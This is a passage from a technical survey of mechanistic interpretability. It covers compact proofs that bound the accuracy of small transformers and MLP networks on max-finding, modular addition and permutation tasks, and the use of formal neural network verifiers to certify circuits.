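| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Low-rank attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 0.675 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.610 |
| Quadratic attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.316 |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 0.283 |

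The sub-cubic proof takes about one-sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower. The proofs in the rows below it save nothing measurable at this size, because they all take 2^21 or 2^22 operations. Their advantage is that the number of operations in particular steps grows more slowly, but every sub-cubic formula still contains the term v²d, because C has to compute the copying table in full. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that table with little computation. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries.

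### Longer lists and other distributions

The case for compact proofs is stronger on longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers and applied the same proof methods. With a vocabulary of 64, the cubic proof took under two minutes and certified average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. For lists of 20, they estimate that brute force would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. They could no longer calculate the true accuracy of these networks, so they estimated it by sampling, which gave 99.5% for lists of 20. Sampling is therefore a strong alternative for anyone who can accept a small chance of error.

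Unlike a single sample, the proofs give a valid bound for any other distribution over the same lists, because C bounds the accuracy on each group of lists separately and one can give the groups different weights. The new bound may be weak, since C will count most of the lists as wrong if the new distribution consists mostly of close cases.

### Counting what the explanation leaves open

Gross and colleagues introduce a measure, unexplained dimensionality, to compare how much understanding goes into each proof. It is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the structure the proof relies on is correct. The more of that behaviour an explanation determines, the fewer values C has to look up case by case.

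The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ lists, which gives 64⁵, or 2³⁰, free values. The five tables of the cubic proof have 12,800 entries in total, consistent with the reported figure of about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs have 2¹² or 2¹³ free values.

Across all the proofs, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to need less computation, which Gross and colleagues call a suggestive correlation. Some correlation is expected, because looking up values case by case both adds unexplained dimensions and takes time. Most of the pattern comes from the large differences between brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. Within the sub-cubic group, both measures barely change.

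They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a better bound for the same amount of computation. Some sub-cubic proofs treat the attention table as rank-one, an approximation that is more accurate for some networks than others. The ratio between the first and second components measures its accuracy. For the proof method with the clearest trend, an increase of 100 in this ratio went with an increase of about 0.02 in the ratio of the bound to the true accuracy. The trend accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. For longer lists and a larger vocabulary, the figure was between 22% and 42%. This supports the idea that more faithful explanations give better bounds, but most of the variation has other causes.

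Across different kinds of proof, the relationship reverses, and the proofs that use the most understanding have the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Proofs that use more of the explanation compress the network further, and compression usually loses something. A fair test of an explanation therefore compares proofs of similar length, as with the mean+diff trick.

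### Small errors that multiply

The fall from 0.675 to 0.316 in the table comes from a single step, bounding the error of the approximation to the attention table. The attention table is the product of four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the largest components from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise, and so did their product. C needs a bound on how far this product can shift the attention score of one number relative to another. Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding this shift in the network they examined closely, and used some of the results in a later talk to illustrate the problem.

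| Method | Bound on the shift |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and read off the answer | 1.8 |
| Multiply some of the matrices and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Multiply all four and use the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Bound the matrices one after another | 97 |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms (overall sizes) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

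All six bounds are valid, and the true value is 1.8. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the true error is about a quarter of that increase, and a bound of 5.7 is still smaller than it. But a bound of 97 equals the score difference between numbers about 14 apart, so a proof that uses it can't rule out that noise makes the head score 37 above 50. Such a proof can certify only lists in which the largest number is about 14 or more above every smaller one, which is only about 40% of lists.

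The bounds grow because each matrix could increase the error from the previous one. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. For the four remainders, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. If their directions of greatest stretch lined up, the product of the matrices could stretch a vector by a factor of about 30. They don't line up, and the product stretches a vector by at most 7.6. But the only way Gross and colleagues found to establish this was to multiply the matrices, which they were trying to avoid.

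Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error and consider it the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. It is much harder to explain briefly why the unimportant parts of a network don't happen to add up to something harmful than to explain what the important parts do. They suspect that there is often no short explanation, and that the errors will compound across layers too. In the talk, they listed the problem's exponential growth with the number of layers as an open question, and suggested addressing it by fine-tuning the network, using sampling, or replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates.

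The noise in this network had some structure, however. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values of the same general size, the shift averaged about 1.3 over 100 trials. The real shift of 1.8 is about four standard deviations higher. They guess that training left larger errors on large numbers, where the gap to the runner-up tends to be wider and a little noise does less harm. A method that assumed random noise would have underestimated the error here, but the worst-case bounds remain valid.

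### Reading a weak bound

Gross and colleagues present compact proofs mainly as a way to measure the quality of an explanation. They take a weak bound as a sign of a gap in understanding, and hold that proving things about networks is difficult because understanding them is difficult. The copying table fits this view, because they could neither explain it fully nor bound it with little computation. The attention table fits less well, because they understood what it does, and the bound became much weaker because of noise that may have no short explanation. A checker who sees a bound of 0.316 can't tell from the number alone whether the explanation is poor or the noise is hard to bound.

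The networks are also far simpler than the ones whose explanations people most want to check. They have one layer, no MLP and no layer normalisation (a rescaling step that most transformers use), and the task has an exactly defined right answer. Later work extended the method to an MLP layer. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks, whose mechanism they had already found with ordinary interpretability methods. The proofs did add smaller observations. For example, replacing the direct table's rows with their average hardly changed the bound, which means the table's contribution barely depends on the last number.

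## Bounding an MLP layer that adds numbers by approximating an integral

The transformers that find the largest number had no MLP layer, so their output split exactly into separate contributions that fit in five tables. An MLP layer prevents this split. Each of its neurons adds up signals from the input and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose one input number adds 3 to a neuron's total. The neuron outputs 4 if a second number adds 1, but 0 if the second number subtracts 5. The first number's effect depends on the second, so no table can list it separately.

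ReLU also stops layers from merging. Ten matrices multiplied together are equivalent to one matrix of the same size, but with a ReLU between each pair, describing the result generally requires all ten. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to bound what an MLP layer does without running it on every input. They chose a network whose other parts researchers already understood.

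### Adding numbers on a circle

The network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Here they wrap at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59, or 11. The network takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs a logit for each possible answer c.

Two earlier studies had left the MLP layer as a black box. Yip and colleagues say that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with constant attention, which always weights a and b equally, and checked their description of the layer's output by trying every input pair. This brute-force check is easy with 59², or 3,481, pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the modulus.

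In the constant-attention networks, the number a becomes a point on a circle at the angle ka, where k is a whole-number frequency multiplied by 2π/59. Attention averages the points for a and b. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at the angle k(a+b)/2, at a distance of |cos(k(a−b)/2)| from the centre. The MLP layer doubles the angle to k(a+b), and the output weights compare it with kc. This gives c a logit proportional to

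|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c)).

The second factor reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm with both factors the "pizza" algorithm. The "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in a network with ordinary attention, has only the second factor.

One frequency isn't enough. At frequency 12, an answer that is off by 5 is off by 60/59 of a turn, just over one full turn, so its second factor is 0.994. At frequency 18, the same answer's second factor is −0.99. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely adds the logits from frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

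### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The layer has 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues broke their weights down into waves and found three patterns:

- Each neuron has one main frequency, nearly always the same for its input and its output. For most neurons, this frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights.
- Each neuron has an input phase φ, an angle that determines which sums it responds to. Its output phase is almost exactly 2φ.
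- The phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread around the whole circle. For frequency 12, neighbouring phases are on average 0.054 radians apart, which implies about 116 neurons.

The distance factor |cos(k(a−b)/2)| is the same for every neuron with a given frequency, so we can set it aside. A neuron with phase φ and weight w then adds to the logit of c

w · ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ).

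This can be treated as the area of a rectangle with width w, whose height is the rest of the expression. With phases all around the circle, the total area of the rectangles approximates the integral of the height over φ from −π to π.

To work out the integral, substitute θ = φ + k(a+b)/2. Then kc + 2φ becomes 2θ − k(a+b−c). A full turn covers the same values wherever it starts, so the limits can stay the same:

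∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − k(a+b−c)) dθ, from −π to π.

ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and is 0 elsewhere. Expanding the second cosine gives a term with cos 2θ and a term with sin 2θ. The sin 2θ term cancels, because its values at θ and −θ are opposite. This leaves

cos(k(a+b−c)) · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ, from −π/2 to π/2.

Since cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), the remaining integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3. An ideal layer with infinitely many neurons would therefore output 2/3 · cos(k(a+b−c)), which peaks at the right answer. The result is the same when cos(k(a−b)/2) is negative, because reversing the sign inside the ReLU shifts the curve by half a turn.

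### One bound for every input

The real layer approximates the integral with a limited number of unevenly spaced rectangles. To bound the resulting error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 part integrates to 0, and because it is linear, one can tabulate its effect separately for each number. The bound covers the |x|/2 part. They calculate it with |x| instead, which doubles the integral to 4/3 · cos(k(a+b−c)).

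The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. For a rectangle of width w centred on its phase, the error is at most w²/2. If 116 equal rectangles were evenly spaced around the circle, their total error would be at most 0.17.

For frequency 12, the actual bound on this error is 0.59. The rectangles have different widths, and when Yip and colleagues lay them side by side, some no longer line up with their phases. The curve repeats every half turn, so they can overlay the two halves of the circle to get narrower rectangles, which lowers the bound to about 0.46. They add another 0.14 because the output phases aren't exactly twice the input phases. Dividing the total by 0.85, the average size of the integral, gives a relative error of at most 0.70.

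This calculation takes time proportional to the number of neurons. Since the bound on the slope doesn't depend on the input, the result holds for all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c at once. Reading the phases off the weights takes longer, and Yip and colleagues leave a faster way of checking the whole layer to future work. A checker should compare the code with the argument, because the paper swaps the error formulas for rectangles that contain their phase and rectangles that don't.

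| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error (brute force) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are not vacuous, since they are below the relative error of 1 that would come from assuming this part of the layer always outputs 0. But they are more than ten times the true errors, because the proof has to assume that every rectangle is off by as much as the slope allows, all in the same direction. In reality, overestimates of the area partly cancel neighboring underestimates, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect without a lot of computation.

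Unlike the compact proofs for the networks that find the largest number, this bound covers only one part of the network and does not guarantee anything about the network's accuracy. It leaves out the x/2 part of the ReLU, the signal that bypasses the MLP layer, and some smaller terms. It also does not show that the right answer scores highest once the four frequencies are added up. Yip and colleagues had to run the network on all 3,481 pairs to establish that it gets every sum right.

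### Other networks, and why the pattern appears

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and in another 27, this was false for fewer than ten neurons. In 78 of those 100, the output phases closely followed the doubling rule at every main frequency.

The 100 networks have 358 combinations of network and frequency. Yip and colleagues report a median bound of 0.40, compared with 0.85 for assuming an output of 0, but this median covers only the 295 combinations whose measured errors were all below 0.1. (Divided by 0.85, as in the table above, the median is 0.47.) They used brute force to select the 295, so the median shows how well the method works when the layer is already known to approximate the integral closely, not what bound to expect for a new network.

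A later paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), helps explain where the pattern comes from. It reports the same doubled phases in a simpler ReLU network that adds modulo 23. The phases at each frequency were balanced around the circle, which lets the errors of individual neurons cancel. The paper also proves, mainly for networks that use x² in place of ReLU, that the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned in a neuron outgrows the others during training.

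The phases don't have to be evenly spaced if there are enough neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network constructed with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a one-neuron network doesn't always lead to a single frequency. A checker therefore has to confirm the pattern in each network's weights.

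### The frequency that earlier accounts missed

A network with constant attention should produce pizza logits. But when Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the actual logits, the pizza formula explained 86% of the variation and the clock formula 98%. For the |x|/2 part of the ReLU alone, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. This part does run the pizza algorithm, so something else in the network must make the full logits fit the clock formula better.

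The pizza algorithm has a weak spot. When the points for a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the centre, the distance factor is close to 0, and the logits hardly distinguish between answers. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond to a second frequency, twice the main one, with a phase of about 2φ + π. Treating this signal separately, they calculated that it contributes

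−(π/2) · cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c)).

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a−b)) is −1, so the contribution is positive and raises the right answer's logit where the main signal fails. When a and b are equal, the contribution is negative, but the main signal is strongest there. Adding the contribution to the main signal therefore makes the logits depend less on the difference between a and b.

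The pattern held for about 84% of neurons in the other networks. This finding is a real gain in understanding, since these small networks were among the best studied in the field. But the proved bound doesn't cover the second frequency. The formula is also only approximate, because both signals pass through the same ReLU.

Yip and colleagues acknowledge that their approach takes a lot of manual mathematics and would need automated tools to be practical. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, in principle, one could build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks down activations from several layers into features. The proof needs an error term for features that affect the same neuron. It also multiplies each layer's error by the most the next layer could amplify it, so errors can compound here too.

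### Testing each step of an explanation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical approach to test Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their clock network, which adds modulo 113. According to this explanation, the network encodes the inputs a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, and picks the answer that fits best.

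Palumbo and colleagues write both the network and the explanation as a chain of steps. One function translates the network's activations into the explanation's variables, and another translates them back. An explanation is valid up to an error rate ε if, at every step, each of four axioms holds on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

| Axiom | Part of the explanation under test | What has to match |
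|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | All steps so far | The network's translated activations |
| 2. Component equivalence | One step | The network's translated activations |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | All steps so far, run in place of the network's | The network's final output |
| 4. Component replaceability | One step, run in place of the network's | The network's final output |

The axioms about single steps are not enough because small errors can add up. If each step is wrong on 5% of inputs, the guarantee for a chain of 20 steps is vacuous. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the original study had evidence similar to axioms 2 and 4 but none for axioms 1 and 3.

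To test an axiom, they count how often it fails on a set of test inputs and report a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. For the modular-addition network, there were no failures and the limit was 0.000335, which corresponds to about 8,940 test pairs, or 70% of the 12,769 possible inputs. Running the rest would have given an exact answer, so the test saves little computation on a network this small. It would save far more on a network with many more possible inputs.

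The result also depends on what counts as a match. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues treated two sets of values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that follows. When they instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, ε was 1 for axioms 1 and 2. They acknowledge that their looser definition limits how well the axioms can validate the network's internal behaviour.

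Checking intermediate steps was more informative on another network, which decides whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. Palumbo and colleagues compared two explanations of what 34 of its neurons detect. The simpler one matched the neurons' activity less closely, with an ε of 0.309 compared with 0.182 for the more complex one. But when they replaced that part of the network with each explanation, the simpler one preserved the final answer better, with an ε of 0.003 compared with 0.013. Tests that score only the final output, such as causal scrubbing, can miss this kind of difference.

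The translations can also hide part of the computation. Unlike causal scrubbing, the axioms can distinguish a network that compares x0 with x1 from one that compares 1/x0 with 1/x1, but only if the translations have to be simple, for example linear. Otherwise a producer could put the step that computes 1/x into the translation, so a checker has to inspect the translations as well as the score.

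## Using a verifier to judge rival explanations of group-operation networks

In 2023, two groups of researchers trained the same kind of small network on the same task and explained it differently. Each group had experimental evidence for its explanation. Their disagreement is a good test of whether compact proofs can help a checker choose between explanations, as well as certify a network's accuracy.

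The task generalises modular addition. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations. Doing one permutation after another always gives a permutation, and every permutation can be undone. Mathematicians call a set of operations that can be combined and undone like this a group. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and should give its highest logit to xy, the result of doing y first and then x. There are 120², or 14,400, possible inputs.

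The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on x to a number that depends only on y and applies ReLU to the sum. The output weights turn the neurons' activity into 120 logits, one for each possible answer.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain the network with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Their main network used two representations. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix that moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space the same way the permutation moves the five objects.

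According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them in the hidden layer. It then scores each possible answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix that undoes z and then applies xy. For the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus 1, so it is highest when z is the right answer.

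The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Keeping only this part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix for xy, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among 120 answers. But that part made up only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons concerned. Most of the rest depended on x alone or y alone. A further 12% fitted none of the matrices for x, y or xy, and the researchers suspected it was a by-product of multiplying with ReLU.

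In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) found no evidence of matrix multiplication in the same kind of network, except for the sign representation. They explain the network with cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. For example, the 24 permutations that send object 5 to place 1 form a coset.

One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether xy belongs to the coset of permutations that send 5 to 1. The neuron uses the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the numbers 1 to 5. The permutation y is applied first and sends 5 to some number j, and x sends some number k to 1. The neuron subtracts the value of j from the value of k, so the result is 0 exactly when j and k are the same, which is when xy sends 5 to 1. A positive result activates the neuron, which raises the logits of answers that don't send 5 to 1. Another neuron with the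 signs reversed does the same for negative results. There are 25 statements of the form "xy sends q to p", and knowing which are true identifies the permutation.

In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, more than 99.2% of neurons had values that clustered at least partly by coset. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects. Stander and colleagues also showed that the evidence from the logits fits both explanations. A network that counts the cosets xy and z have in common will produce logits that correlate with the traces, even if it never multiplies matrices.

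### Interventions that several mechanisms pass

To confirm their explanation, Stander and colleagues changed the networks in ways that should either break a coset mechanism or leave it intact. The results matched their predictions. They were especially struck that replacing ReLU with the absolute value improved the loss, a result they thought the matrix explanation could not predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only cosets are single numbers and the whole group, so a coset mechanism is impossible. Every intervention still changed the results in the same direction.

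| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to each neuron | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

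The surprising result with the absolute value occurs because the linear half of ReLU cancels out across neurons, as in the modular-addition networks, leaving only the absolute-value half. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles that half, which makes a network that is already right more confident. As with causal scrubbing, failing the test would have counted against the explanation, but passing it could not distinguish the explanation from its rivals.

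### Why the right answer wins

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier papers had missed. Each representation in the network has a small set of vectors that the group permutes. For the standard representation, these are the five evenly spaced points. All the neurons for such a set project its points onto one shared direction, which gives a number for each point. We can call these numbers v₁ to v₅ and reuse the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

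Each of the 25 pairs of places p and q has a neuron, or several that act as one. The neuron's activity is ReLU(v_k − v_j), where y sends q to j and x sends k to p. This is the coset neuron described earlier. Wu and colleagues add that all 25 use the same five values and have equal total strength, and that the same five points determine the output weights. When the neuron is active, it lowers the logit of every answer that sends q to p, relative to the other answers.

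Adding up the 25 contributions gives

logit(z) = constant − Σ ReLU(v_w(j) − v_j), summed over j from 1 to 5,

where w is the permutation that undoes y, does z and then undoes x. If z is the right answer, w leaves every object in place, so all five terms are 0. Any other answer moves some of the values around. Moving them can't change their total, so if the five values are all different, at least one term must be positive. The right answer therefore has the highest logit. Wu and colleagues prove that no answer can beat the right one for the standard representation and some others, whatever the shared direction is.

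The penalty depends only on w, which describes how the candidate answer relates to the two inputs. If w swaps objects 1 and 2, the penalty is 2, and if it swaps 1 and 5, the penalty is 8. No wrong answer has a penalty below 2, so the right answer leads by 2 on all 14,400 inputs. Separate neurons for the sign representation widen the lead by penalising answers whose number of swaps is odd when it should be even, or the reverse. These include every answer where w is a single swap.

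The earlier papers were both right about individual neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights follow their pattern if and only if the weights come from a single representation and are constant on cosets. But neither earlier paper explained how the neurons combine. The matrix explanation leaves out how ReLU performs the multiplication. The coset explanation requires a neuron's total to be 0 when xy is in the coset, but many choices of values satisfy that, including poor ones for which the total is also close to 0 on other inputs.

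The new explanation also solves a puzzle from the first paper. Networks learned the standard representation much more often than the product of the standard and sign representations, even though both have matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has 5 members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest set for the product has 10 members and needs 100 of the 128 available neurons.

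### A verifier that distrusts the interpretation

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues followed the approach that Gross and colleagues had used for networks that find the largest number. They wrote a verifier, V(θ, G, π), which takes the network's weights θ, the group G and an interpretation π, and returns a lower bound on accuracy. For any interpretation at all, they require

V(θ, G, π) ≤ the true accuracy of θ on G.

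Without this condition, a producer could simply write a high accuracy into π. Here π labels each neuron with a representation, a set of vectors, a direction and a strength. The verifier then works as follows:

1. It checks that the group really permutes each set of vectors, that all neurons for a set use the same direction, and that the strengths are equal.
2. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the interpretation exactly.
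3. It runs the idealised network on a single input and records the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
4. For each of the 14,400 inputs, it bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
5. It counts the inputs on which the margin is larger than the possible error.

Suppose the margin is 10. On one input, the real logit of the right answer is 1 lower than in the idealised network, and no wrong answer's logit is off by more than 5. The right answer must then still lead by at least 4, so the input counts as correct. (One lemma in the paper's appendix compares the margin with the largest error in a single logit, which isn't enough, because the right answer can fall while a wrong one rises. The verifier's own steps allow for both errors.)

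Brute force calculates 120 logits from 128 neurons for each of 120² inputs, which takes about 128 × 120³, or 221 million, multiplications. The verifier saves a factor of 120 in two places. In step 3, one run of the idealised network stands in for all inputs, because the margin is the same everywhere. In step 4, it bounds the error in all 120 logits at once:

error ≤ max|u_z − ũ_z| · |h| + max|ũ_z| · |h − h̃| + max|c_z − c̃_z|.

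Here h is the list of neuron activities on the input, u_z is the list of output weights for answer z, and c_z is a constant that the network adds to the logit for z. A tilde marks the idealised version, bars around a list mean its length as a vector, and each maximum is over all answers z. The maxima are the same for every input, so the verifier calculates them only once.

The number of operations is therefore 128 × 120², about 1.8 million, times a constant. On a laptop processor, the verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.20. The verifier was about 3 times as fast, far below a factor of 120, presumably because of that constant and fixed overheads. The advantage should increase for larger groups.

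The 0.75 seconds also exclude the time spent producing the interpretation π. An automated procedure does this, and its step of sorting the neurons' vectors into clusters is fragile. Wu and colleagues ran the procedure several times per network and kept the interpretation with the best bound. Every bound the verifier returns is valid, so choosing the best one needs no correction, unlike choosing among several confidence intervals.

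### What the verifier could prove

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects, and every network's true accuracy was close to 100%. The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The average bound was 50.4%, but few networks were near it. About half had a bound close to 100%, and most of the others had a vacuous bound of 0%.

Forty-five networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the direction varied between neurons, and these networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had got stuck at a poor solution. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer neurons, much as the modular-addition networks approximate an integral. The remaining 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7% and accounted for practically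 all of the overall average.

The verifier checks for the shared direction and relies on every pair being present, so it inevitably did poorly on networks that lack these features. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, and Wu and colleagues only noticed that they did not understand almost half of the networks when they tried to prove a bound.

Wu and colleagues obtained useful bounds for some networks on two other groups, but the explanation fitted fewer of them. It failed for 48% of networks trained on the 24 permutations of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. Missing pairs were more common in groups whose sets of vectors are large relative to the group. They have only preliminary observations for groups whose representations require complex numbers.

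### Wrong, incomplete or hard to prove

Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset explanation. It averages each neuron's input values within the cosets that π specifies, and assumes the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify. The verifier's bound was 0% for every network. The idealised coset networks had a positive margin, but the possible error was much larger. The explanation omits the constants that the network adds to the logits, which were large, so Wu and colleagues also trained networks without them, but the bounds were still vacuous.

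They built no verifier for the matrix explanation, which treats the ReLU layer as a black box and so offers no shortcut for checking it. So although they claim that the earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound, they directly tested only one of them.

The coset explanation correctly describes how the neurons cluster, but it is incomplete, which is at least part of the reason its bound failed. The proof strategy may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a rigorous bound is itself an informal step. They also designed the verifier for the coset explanation, which rivals their own, so its supporters could reasonably ask to write a different one. Any sound verifier would be acceptable, and one that gave a good bound from cosets alone would overturn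 the comparison.

The same paper also shows that a bound can fail even when the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their method to bound the networks' loss instead of their accuracy, but got no meaningful bound. They used the same explanation and networks that had given accuracy bounds close to 100%, and changed only the quantity being bounded and the last steps of the proof.

A good bound is much better evidence. It requires the real network to stay close to the idealised one on almost every input, and the idealised one to be regular enough for a single run to cover all inputs. An invented mechanism is unlikely to meet both conditions. But a bound can't distinguish between two descriptions of the same idealised weights. Wu and colleagues offer a second reading of their formula, in which the network learns a plane that separates the matrix of the right answer from all the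 others. The verifier would return the same bound for both readings.

*Evaluating Explanations* opens with this dispute to show why the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations, and it rates compact proofs as promising. Louis Jaburi, one of its two authors, also started the project that produced the verifier. The paper describes the two earlier mechanisms as inconsistent with each other. They do conflict on how the neurons combine, but not on what each neuron computes.

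Removing the noise that makes proofs hard can make a failed bound easier to interpret. In the AI safety podcast episode AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross said he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress this noise until one can prove things about them. Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues announced a paper on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. If a bound stayed vacuous after such training, noise would be a less convincing explanation. But the certificate would apply to the fine-tuned network, and a checker who cares about the original would still need evidence that the two work in the same way.

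## Circuits certified by neural network verifiers and by randomized smoothing

Wu and colleagues had to write a new verifier for each explanation, and each verifier applied to only one kind of network. General-purpose neural network verifiers avoid this by taking any supported network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and trying to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use one of these verifiers to search for circuits in image networks and to prove that each circuit agrees with the full network.

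### How a verifier covers a whole region

A verifier calculates with ranges of values instead of single inputs. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is valid but loose, because the two ReLUs can't both output 1 for the same x. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the range of x at 0. If x is positive, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is x. Otherwise, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is −x. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which is the true maximum.

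Any ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative may need to be split into two cases, and n such ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers therefore try to get tight bounds before they split. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which passes linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges and adjusts them to tighten the bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools, of which α,β-CROWN came first. A verifier reports that the property holds, returns a counterexample, or runs out of time.

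### Two guarantees of agreement

The first guarantee is input robustness. For every input z in a region, the circuit's output has to stay close to the network's:

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ.

Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with every removed component set to a fixed value, and δ is the tolerance. The region contains every image that differs from one of a few sample images by at most ε at each pixel.

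The second guarantee, patching robustness, fixes the circuit's input at a sample image x and varies the removed components. These components take the values they would have if the full network ran on an image z, which can be any image in a region. This resembles resampling ablation, except that it covers every replacement from the region instead of a random few. It is less strict than pessimal ablation in the compact proofs, which can combine worst cases that no single input produces.

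Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into a single larger network. For input robustness, both receive the same image, and the verifier must prove that their outputs differ by at most δ. For patching robustness, the full network receives z and the circuit receives x, while extra connections copy the removed components' values from the full network into the circuit. Checking both guarantees at once requires three branches.

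In the main experiments on classifiers, the circuit and the network are compared only on the logit of the correct class. A certified circuit can therefore predict a different class from the network, because nothing limits the other logits. Hadad and colleagues also tried stricter measures on an MNIST classifier with 34 neurons. Circuits averaged 15.8 neurons under the main measure and 28.1 when every logit had to stay within 4 of the network's.

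### Four kinds of minimality

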